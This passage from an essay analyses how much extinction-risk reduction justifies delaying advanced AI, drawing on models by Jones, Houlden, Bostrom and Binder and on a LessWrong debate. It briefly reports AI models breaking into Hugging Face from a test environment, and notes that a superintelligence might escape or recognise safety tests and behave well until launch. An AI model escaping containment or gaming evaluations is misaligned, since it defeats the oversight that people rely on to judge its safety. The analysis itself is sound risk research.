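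However, AI might not raise her income as fast as everyone else's. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total income from work in 2030 is almost the same as it would be without AI, and practically all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been, while other wages are 34% higher. They calculate that a transfer of about 9% of national income would make up for the income office and professional workers lose, but they know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to new technology. Without such a transfer, some workers would be better off if the boom came later. The model covers only the United States, so it gives little idea of what would happen to people living on $3 a day.

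Governments could compensate people for lost income more easily than for a missing cure, since nobody can give a patient a drug that does not exist yet. During a delay, a government could borrow money to pay poor people more, and richer people would repay the debt once growth speeds up. Later generations would then pay part of the cost of a delay that was partly for their own safety. To help the 65-year-old woman, the money would have to reach her within eight years.

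## How much safety a year of delay must buy

About 63 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lose 63 million lives. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.76 percentage points. Cutting that risk from 10% to 9%, for example, would save 83 million people on average, 20 million more than the delay would lose.

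A delay has to add less safety to be worthwhile if AI would prevent fewer deaths. The high, middle and low cases in this table are the earlier estimates of deaths prevented.

| Deaths a year that AI would prevent | Break-even for a one-year delay | Break-even for a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| All 63 million | 0.76 points | 7.6 points |
| 41 million (high case) | 0.49 points | 4.9 points |
| 21 million (a third of all deaths) | 0.25 points | 2.5 points |
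| 7 million (middle case) | 0.08 points | 0.8 points |
| 450,000 (low case) | 0.005 points | 0.05 points |

The 0.76 figure is slightly too high if the AI is dangerous, because some of the people who die waiting would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. If launching now carries a risk *p* of catastrophe, a year of delay must lower that risk by roughly 0.76 × (1 − *p*) percentage points to break even, which is 0.61 when *p* is 20%.

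The promise of very long lives doesn't make delay far worse relative to catastrophe, because a catastrophe would also take those long lives away. Suppose AI would give people another thousand years. A person who dies waiting would lose that thousand years, and so would each of the 8.3 billion people a catastrophe would kill, so the extra years cancel out when we compare the two losses.

The break-even is lower if AI's benefits are smaller. If AI would add 20 years to each life, a person who dies just before it arrives loses 20 years. In a catastrophe, the average person would lose about 60 years, made up of those 20 and about 40 that she would have had anyway. Because 20 is a third of 60, the break-even falls to a third of 0.76, or 0.25 points, even if AI would have helped all 63 million.

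### The rates people have defended

Katja Grace argues in *Winning the power to lose* (2025) that people who want to speed up AI and those who want to slow it down mostly want the same outcome, so whichever side gets its way will still lose if it is wrong about the danger. Several people replied that the two sides also disagree about values, and some quantified the disagreement.

Logan Riggs counted everyone alive equally, rounded the yearly death rate to 1%, and concluded that a year's delay is worth it only if it cuts the risk by at least one percentage point. A parent who cared mostly about her own young children should accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or perhaps even 0.02, because young children rarely die in any given year.

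In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) would clearly accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one. His threshold therefore lies somewhere between 0.1 and 10 points per year of delay. In the discussion under Grace's essay, he suggested that the common-sense threshold is closer to 1 point a year than to 0.1. He is right to refuse the ten-year delay if AI would save more than about 8 million people a year. Preventing a quarter of all deaths would save more than that, but in the middle case, where AI would prevent 7 million deaths a year, the ten-year delay would be just worth it.

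Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, gave two much lower rates. He would accept a year of delay if it cut risk by about 0.1 percentage points, all things considered, or by only 0.002 points if deaths were the only downside of waiting. The second figure is about 350 times smaller than the yearly death rate because he cares mostly about the long-term future and gives the deaths of one generation little weight by comparison. Nearly all of the 0.1 points therefore comes from other concerns. He assumed that at least the US government was already working hard to make AI safe, and he worried that a war or pandemic during the delay might leave AI in less careful hands. He put the chance of such a shock at around 1% a year.

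Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum where this exchange took place, thought 0.1 points was still too high for society. He would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get very capable AI a year earlier, and guessed that society would accept about 0.01%. Greenblatt replied that governments already seem to tolerate large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce at some cost.

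Barnett based his guess about common sense on how people behave. Societies spend enormous sums on health care and very little on preventing extinction, run up debts, and have fewer and fewer children. Greenblatt answered that they spend even less on ageing research, which by the same reasoning suggests they care little about preventing deaths from old age. He thought people care far more about the young, and suggested starting from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year. He then halved it to allow for concern about children, which brought him back to roughly 0.1%. Barnett pointed out that a lot of ordinary medicine and campaigns against smoking also slow ageing, though they aren't called ageing research, and Greenblatt partly agreed.

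The highest of these rates is 500 times the lowest, although everyone in the exchange roughly agreed on how many people die each year. The differences come from how much they care about people not yet born, how bad they think it is to die old, and what else they think could go wrong during a delay.

Barnett and Greenblatt also disagree about how much safer a delay would make AI. Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction in the next 30 years at about 4%, and doubts that a one-year pause would reduce it much. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems they found, and that a pause would interrupt this process for AI. Greenblatt thinks a two-year pause at the right moment, when AI can do all the safety research itself, would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about half, or maybe a third.

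Suppose Barnett is right about the size of the risk and Greenblatt about the effect of a pause. Halving a 4% risk over two years removes two percentage points, which is more than the 1.5 needed even if AI would have saved everyone who died in the meantime. Cutting it by a third removes 1.3 points, which is slightly too little. Greenblatt's fractions are for the risk of takeover, which might not kill everyone, so they may not apply exactly to extinction. Even with a risk as low as 4%, someone who accepts the highest estimate of deaths from delay can still favour a pause if it works about as well as Greenblatt expects.

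A short delay can also be worthwhile when the average reduction in risk per year is too small to justify a long one. If the first year of Barnett's ten-year delay cut risk by 0.9 points and the other nine years cut it by 0.1 in total, people now alive would benefit from the first year of delay but not from the rest. Bostrom models launch dates to calculate when to stop waiting.

All these rates depend on counting a 1% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 1% of people, and on assuming that a gamble is worth taking whenever it saves more lives on average. Few people are comfortable with this. When Yair Halberstadt asked Riggs about a switch with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of making them immortal, Riggs's gut reaction was not to flip it. David Patterson imagined giving a friend's six-year-old daughter an injection with a 10% chance of killing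 her and a 50% chance of letting her live to 200. If she would otherwise live to 80, the injection adds more than 50 years to her life on average, but her mother and almost anyone else would be very upset.

The injection is wrong partly because nobody asked the mother. Risk aversion is another reason to refuse such gambles, and economists have a standard way of allowing for it.

### How much risk would faster growth justify?

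*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version 2024) studies how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. It uses a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each level of consumption is for a person.

Jones imagines a planner who wants the highest expected welfare and can switch on an AI. While the AI runs, consumption grows by 10% a year, but each year there is also some chance that it kills everyone. A person who consumes *c* has utility

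u(*c*) = ū + *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log *c* if γ = 1

where γ is risk aversion. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich a person becomes.

Jones sets ū using the value that Americans place on their lives. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times what she consumes in a year. Call this ratio *v*. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction *g* and has a probability δ of killing everyone, so the planner should keep it running as long as

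δ × *v* < *g*

The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption, both measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, so *v* rises until the planner switches the AI off.

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the planner stops when *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ. If γ is 1 (log utility), *v* rises so slowly that it takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times as rich. The chance of extinction over those years is one in three. If γ is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's, so *v* reaches 10 once consumption has risen 57%. The planner stops after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 3, she stops in less than two and a half years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

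If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility. Ten per cent growth would then be worth the risk only if *v* were below 5, and it is already 6. Jones calls both risk figures completely made up. He uses them to show how much a small difference in risk changes the answer, and nobody can yet measure the risk that precisely.

### Longer life and the limits of wealth

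Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. The planner can launch AI, which immediately kills everyone with some probability, or never launch it. If people survive, their incomes grow by 10% a year instead of 2%. AI may also halve the mortality hazard from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones also considers a "singularity" that makes income infinite overnight. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept.

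| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a planner with a γ of 2 or 3, longer life matters far more than any amount of money. If γ is 2, a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 at today's consumption, 6.9 at ten times that, and approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. So wealth can make a year of life at most a sixth better than it is now. But a second year of life is as good as the first, and without discounting, a second century would be as good as the first. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being "in the same units" because both change life expectancy.

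This also explains why the answers in the bottom two rows are all close to 25% when mortality halves. Jones assumes that people discount the future by 1% a year. With a mortality hazard of 1%, a person expects 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50, discounted years of life. If the hazard falls to 0.5%, she expects 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. A 25% chance of losing those 67 years leaves her with an expected 50, so she would accept up to a 25% risk for the longer life alone. The higher income raises that limit by a few percentage points. Without discounting, she would compare 200 years with 100 and accept a risk of up to 50%.

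Jones's planner also counts people born later, but only the gap between the discount rate and the birth rate affects these results. A society that ignored everyone not yet born and discounted its own future by 1% a year would get the same answers, so the figures can represent the interests of people alive today. But they depend on the assumption that, apart from the discount, a person's 150th year is as good as her 50th. Someone who cares less about a second century of life would accept less risk.

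Greenblatt arrived at similar numbers without a model. He guessed that if delay did not reduce the danger, ordinary concern for people now alive would rule out launching once AI was likely to kill somewhere between 5% and 20% of them. He added that most people dislike risk and might set the limit much lower. Jones also thinks his own limits may be too high for many people, because his planner considers a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population equally bad, and many people feel that extinction is worse.

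People would also choose different limits. Extra income matters most to the poor, so they have more reason to take risks for it. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), quotes Jones as warning that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

### A gamble that can wait

A planner who would accept a 29% risk rather than never have AI should not necessarily take a 20% risk today. Jones's second model leaves out the option of launching later, when the AI might be safer. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling, and only then use calculations like his.

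His equations also give a rough estimate of how much safety would justify waiting. Consider the planner with a γ of 2 who expects 10% growth and half the mortality, and suppose launching now has a 20% chance of killing everyone. She should wait a year if that would lower the risk to about 19.7%. She loses little by waiting, because 99% of people survive the year and enjoy living through it. If the risk today is 5%, waiting has to lower it by about 0.6 percentage points, because those who die waiting would probably have survived the launch. So the same planner can accept a very large risk when the alternative is never launching, but refuse it when waiting a year would make the risk slightly smaller.

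Tom Houlden studied pauses directly in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that extends Jones's first model. Jones assumed that the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Houlden lets it grow by 2% a year without AI, which makes AI less valuable. With almost log utility, 10% growth with AI and a 1% yearly risk, the planner now runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, which lowers the total chance of extinction from about 31% to about 14%.

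Houlden then considers a six-month pause before launching an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. Researchers use the pause to cut that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves welfare only if risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or researchers achieve the larger cut. In the best case, the pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. When those conditions aren't met, it can lower that value by around 0.4%, entirely because the income arrives later. Houlden's pause calculations leave out both the people who die waiting and the longer lives that AI might bring, so they don't measure the loss that troubles people with terminal illnesses.

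Houlden lets the planner choose how long to pause, and assumes that each year of waiting reduces the yearly risk by a fixed percentage. In his original results, the best pause in one case was five years, which cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%. With a lower discount rate, the best pause was 13 years, which cut it to 0.27%. In most other cases, it was best not to pause.

In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code behind these last results had found local rather than global optima, so it could settle on the best of several similar choices and miss a much better one further away. This is an easy mistake to make with pauses because a pause of a few months may reduce welfare while one of several years raises it, and a program that starts at zero and tries only small changes will never find the longer one. Houlden left the old table in place, but his corrected code finds that some pause is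 best in additional cases, so the original table made pausing look worse than it is in this model.

Houlden adds that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invest in safety while it lasts.

### What safety is worth in money

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and calculates how much to spend on making it less dangerous. He starts from COVID-19, which killed roughly 0.3% of the people it infected. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output trying to avoid it. Jones does not think 4% was necessarily the right amount, but many experts believe the danger from AI is at least as large as that from COVID-19.

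American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

The same price gives a rough value for the income people lose through a delay. If AI raises growth from 2% to 5.4% a year, a one-year delay leaves incomes about 3% lower from then on. For someone with 40 years to live, that adds up to about 1.2 years of her present income, or around $100,000. Judged by lost income alone, the delay would have to cut catastrophe risk by about one percentage point to be worth it for her. If AI raises growth only to 2.5%, a cut of less than 0.2 points would be enough. Both figures should be lower for a risk-averse person, because much of the loss would come when she was already richer.

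In Jones's spending model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for about a decade, and then face a single risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

Here δ is the risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when people spend 1% more on safety. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption. An average American's remaining life is valued at about $10 million and she consumes $56,000 a year, so *V* is about 180. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income on safety.

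That shortcut treats η as fixed, although it changes with the amount people spend. In the full model, Jones starts with a 1% risk and assumes that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the 1% risk.

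These results give no weight to people not yet born. When Jones adds concern for a future population the size of today's, the best share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values, including risks between zero and 2%. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and almost always exactly zero in the rest. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, an initial risk of 0.1% would be too small to justify any spending.

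The calculation's weakest assumption is about how much spending reduces risk. Jones has no evidence that spending a year's output would remove half of the removable risk. And 15.8% of American output is about $4.6 trillion a year, far more than safety researchers could sensibly use now. His assumption about the size of the risk is cautious by comparison. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. When he allows for risks of up to 10%, the average best share of output to spend rises to 20.7%.

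As Jones notes, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue similarly in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending against existential risks even if it gives no weight to future generations. At Jones's prices, a programme that lowered every American's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save about 340,000 lives on average and be worth $3.4 trillion to Americans alive today.

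Concern for the living can therefore support both faster AI and much more spending on safety. The two aims conflict when the extra safety takes time. In Jones's baseline case, spending alone lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is equivalent to saving about 27 million lives worldwide. In the middle case above, a delay of almost four years would lead to as many deaths. If spending can make AI that much safer without slowing it down, people who are already ill face less risk and still get their treatments on time.

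## Bostrom's model of the best launch date for people alive today

In a paper on launch dates released in February 2026, Bostrom compares humanity's choice about superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, she might live for several months, with a small daily risk of dying that adds up. Surgery could kill her at once, but if it works she gains many years. If a more skilful surgeon may become available, she also has to decide how long to wait. Bostrom rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone now alive is on course to die within decades.

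A surgical patient chooses for herself, but launching superintelligence would be like operating on everybody at once. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments under Bostrom's post that the analysis leaves out what the patient wants and treats the decision as a planner's. Bostrom replied that a patient presumably makes the final decision but may still want somebody to work out the odds. Häggström says in *Full speed ahead* that a launch should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

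### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, everyone gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good and can expect another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

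(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

Life after a successful launch might also be better. Let *m₀* and *m₁* be the mortality hazards before and after, and *q₀* and *q₁* the quality of a year of life before and after. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − (*q₀m₁*)/(*q₁m₀*).

| Life expectancy after success | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
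|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row is for an AI that adds only 20 years to people's lives, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to reverse. The limit of 97% therefore depends mostly on the hope of reversing ageing. Bostrom adds that a badly aligned AI might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept an even higher chance of misalignment.

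As with the risks that Jones's planner would accept, these limits apply only if the alternative is never having superintelligence at all.

### When to stop waiting

The second model lets people choose the launch date. They face a hazard of *m₀* = 1/40 a year until the launch and *m₁* = 1/1,400 afterwards. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p₀* and falls as safety research advances, so that a launch after *t* years has a risk of *p₀*e^(−*rt*). If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), which is 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. Life expectancy with a launch at time *t* is

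*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m₀t*))/*m₀* + e^(−*m₀t*) × (1 − *p₀*e^(−*rt*)) × 1/*m₁*

The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best date:

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately.

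Rearranging the formula shows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*) and then launch. Above that level, another year of research improves a person's chance of surviving the launch enough to outweigh the 2.5% chance that she dies during the year, but below it the improvement is too small. The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach the threshold but not the threshold itself.

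Suppose the risk is 20% now and falls by 10% a year. The threshold is 18.6%, so the best wait is 0.67 years (about eight months). If the risk is instead 50% and falls by 5% a year, the threshold is 32%, and the risk takes 8.8 years to fall that far. People would then launch with almost a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, because further safety progress would be too slow to justify more deaths from waiting.

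Bostrom calculates the best wait for a wide range of risks and rates of progress. This is part of his table:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
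| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The published table lists 14.3 years, but the model's formula gives 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model reported the error in a comment on Bostrom's post.

The longest waits come when risk is high and progress is slow. If research quickly makes AI safe, nobody needs to wait long, and if research achieves nothing, there is no point in waiting. This explains why the model's results include a recommendation to launch at a 95% risk, the result that most alarmed Häggström. It appears only in the top row, which assumes that the risk will never fall and that everyone would otherwise die within a normal lifespan. That row also gives no weight to anyone born later, and a person who thinks the risk might fall should not use it.

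The assumed 1,400 years of life after success hardly affect the timing model's results, because the length of that life nearly cancels out, as it does in the simpler break-even calculation. Some readers thought the number had determined the results, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". But with risk falling 10% a year, changing it to a billion years would shorten the wait only from eight months to five at an initial risk of 20%, and from 9.4 years to 9.1 at 50%.

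A much smaller benefit does change the answer. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same formula would give a wait of about 11 years in the first worked case and 30 years in the second.

### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

Discounting later years at 3% makes a long life much less valuable. At that rate, Bostrom's 40 years are worth about 18 years of life today, and 1,400 years are worth only about 33. The highest risk at which launching is still better than never launching therefore falls from 97% to 44%. The best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years in the first case, and from 8.8 years to 15 in the second.

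If life after the launch is also twice as good, the highest acceptable risk goes back up to 72%. People in the first case should then launch immediately, and those in the second should wait 5.7 years. But a better life can justify only so much haste, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, they should wait about three and a half years even if the future would be infinitely good.

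Discounting future years can favor either waiting or launching sooner, depending on how good life would be after the launch. If life would be longer but no better than it is now, an impatient person has more reason to wait because she cares less about the extra centuries. If it would be much better, she has more reason to launch because she wants the improvement soon.

Bostrom then adds risk aversion. He values a total of *x* discounted, quality-adjusted years at *x*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), with γ at 0.26, a typical figure from research on how people value length of life. This raises the best wait before launch in the first case from zero to 1.1 years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, by which time the risk has fallen to about 21%. Another common formula for risk aversion makes little difference.

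Someone with a γ of 0.26 is still fairly willing to take risks. Before discounting, she would accept a 40% chance of dying today in return for doubling the life she has left. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a 50% chance. If γ were 0.9, the limit in the launch-or-never model would fall from 97% to about 30%, again before discounting, and at 1 or above no risk of immediate death would be acceptable. Jones's values of 2 or 3 describe how people value extra consumption, so they are not comparable with these. The research Bostrom draws on concerns lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows how people who had already lived for 500 years would value another 500.

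### Pausing once the AI exists

A steady rate of safety progress is unrealistic. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom then expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns.

In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the AI becomes available, and then by 25% over the next year. It falls by 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and by 2% a year after that. A 20% risk would drop to 14% in less than four months and to 10.5% after 1.3 years. At 5% a year, the risk would then take another five years to reach 8%.

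These rates are assumptions, though others have made similar guesses. Greenblatt thought a well-timed two-year pause might halve the risk of a takeover. Amodei's remark that a pause made little sense in 2023 also relies on the idea that researchers learn more from stronger models.

The table shows the best pause if the AI were available today and progress slowed to 5% a year after the burst. The calculation includes the 3% discount rate, a life twice as good after launch, and risk aversion.

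| Mortality hazard during the pause | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1/40 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubles to 1/20 | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Falls to 1/1,400 | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |

Several of these pauses end exactly when a phase of faster progress does. People should wait while the research is going quickly and launch when it slows down.

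People's risk of death might double if AI systems just short of superintelligence helped people make biological weapons or provoked a major war. It might fall if medicine learned to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall around the time such AI arrives, because trials and manufacturing would delay new medicines. But in one of his examples, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly postpone superintelligence for 50 years, with less risk of dying during the wait than they would now face in ten years.

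One critic in the comments objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail. The objection is fair, because a person who expects ordinary medicine to slow ageing within 20 years should accept a longer delay than the ones in his main tables. Bostrom answered that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

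If people can also choose how quickly to reach superintelligence, they should often hurry, because an early year of research improves safety less than a year spent with the finished system, and people die at the same rate in both. Suppose superintelligence is five years away by default, safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then, and a launch today would carry a 20% risk. Bostrom finds it best to build the AI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than by default. If a launch today would carry an 80% risk, people should take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2.

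All of this assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch, but running a dangerous system inside a laboratory may also be risky. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so from a closed test environment. If an unreleased superintelligence could escape, the months when researchers learn most might also be among the most dangerous.

### Letting tests decide

In Bostrom's last model, unlike in the earlier ones, the people choosing a launch date don't know how large the risk is. When the AI becomes available, its risk of killing everyone is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The AI fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so an AI with a 20% risk has an 80% chance of passing.

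After each result, people update their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or keep working. The best launch date therefore depends on the results. In the scenario from the last table, they wait 1.4 years on average if the true risk started at 1%, and 8.9 years if it started at 99%.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the average wait. In that same scenario, they lengthen it from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety progress after the initial burst is 10% a year instead of 5%, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are still better off with tests in the second scenario, because they no longer spend years waiting when the AI appears fairly safe in tests.

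The benefit is small, at most 3.6% in Bostrom's measure of welfare, partly because he assumes that the tests are infrequent and crude. He also doesn't model the possibility that a capable AI might recognise a test and behave well until its launch, in which case a long series of passes would be much weaker evidence of safety than he assumes.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should move quickly until they have AI capable of becoming superintelligent, then be ready to slow down before they scale it up and release it widely. When he discusses actual policy, he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

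Bostrom also says that the analysis "does not on its own imply" support for any particular policy. Nobody can directly set the launch date, and attempts to change it would have other effects. The paper treats the world's population as a single group, although he argues separately that the best launch date for the old, the sick and the poor is generally earlier than for others. In the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

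Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies, but he chose to publish that analysis first and leave the other for later. Kulveit expected people to quote the slogan and the surgery comparison as a general case for acceleration, regardless of the paper's qualifications. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

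The disclaimer matters because the slogan depends on the assumptions. Hurrying to build the AI makes sense only if people will then pause. Suppose developers reach superintelligence five years early and release it at once because a competitor is close behind. They have given up five years of safety research and get no windfall in return. At present, as Bostrom notes, any leading company is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead unless its rivals paused too.

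### Using the death rates people actually face

The most questionable number in the timing model is its annual death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%. The real rate is 0.76%, so the model gives over three times the real number of deaths in the first year. This doesn't affect a choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on the average of 40 remaining years of life. But the choice of *when* to launch depends on how many people die during the wait.

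Putting 0.76% into Bostrom's formula makes the best wait much longer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, the threshold for launching drops from 18.6% to about 6%, and the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 5% a year, the best wait grows from 8.8 years to 28. The results using 0.76% are recalculations and do not appear in Bostrom's paper.

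They overcorrect, though, because the people now alive will age. A constant annual death rate of 0.76% would give them 132 more years on average. A better calculation ages the present world population year by year, using rough present-day death rates for each age. The share of today's people who die each year then rises from 0.76% to roughly 0.9% after ten years and 1.25% after twenty. The launch rule stays the same, except that *m₀* is now the death rate in the year of the decision.

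The table compares the best waiting times under Bostrom's hazard with those from this rough life table. The second row discounts later years at 3%, and the last two also assume that life is better after the launch.

| | 20% risk, falling 10% a year: Bostrom's hazard | 20% risk: life table | 50% risk, falling 5% a year: Bostrom's hazard | 50% risk: life table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 8 months | 9–10 years | 8.8 years | about 20 years |
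| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| Discounting, life twice as good | launch now | 2.3 years | 5.7 years | 12 years |
| Discounting, life ten times as good | launch now | launch now | 5 months | nearly 5 years |

In the first row, people launch at a risk of about 7% instead of 19%, or 18% instead of 32%. Realistic death rates make the case for waiting considerably stronger if AI's main benefit is longer life. Death rates matter less if people expect life to become much better and are impatient for it, because everyone who waits then loses something, not only those who die.

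The correction also affects pauses after the AI exists, but less evenly. At a 20% starting risk, the best pause in the scenario above is still 1.3 years, because progress slows so sharply at that point. At a 50% risk, the correction lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to about six. Leaving risk aversion aside, the advice to hurry beforehand still holds at a 20% risk but becomes roughly a toss-up at 50%. The advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth" therefore depends less on the death rate than the eight-month wait does, but much more on the assumed burst of safety progress.

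One reader tested the model by asking how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With Bostrom's own hazard, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. For people willing to give up half, every wait in Bostrom's basic table became at least 28 years.

The reader's test involves a moral view that Bostrom had set aside, but it also shows that expected years vary little with the launch date within the model itself. In the first case, launching immediately gives people 1,120 expected years, and choosing the best date adds less than one more. Waiting five years reduces the total by about 26 years, or 2.4%. A modest concern for anything the model leaves out could outweigh these differences. The precise figure of eight months therefore deserves little weight, even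 from someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), a forerunner that Bostrom cites, uses a much lower hazard because it looks for the launch date that gives *humanity* the best chance of survival. Waiting exposes humanity to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, which superintelligence might prevent, while launching carries a one-time risk from the AI itself. At the best date, another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as the other dangers would lower humanity's chance of surviving until launch.

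The calculation is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses the risk of human extinction in place of the risk of individual death. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year and AI risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch when AI risk is just under 1%. If AI risk starts at 20%, it takes about 29 years to fall that far. Most of the difference between eight months and 29 years comes from the change in which risk is counted.

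### The lottery that kills 97%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can also represent the expected *fraction* of people who die when superintelligence is launched. A reader concluded from this that if people should accept a 97% chance that everybody dies in return for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, then by the same arithmetic they should accept a plan almost everyone would find monstrous, one certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, so that the other 3% can live that long.

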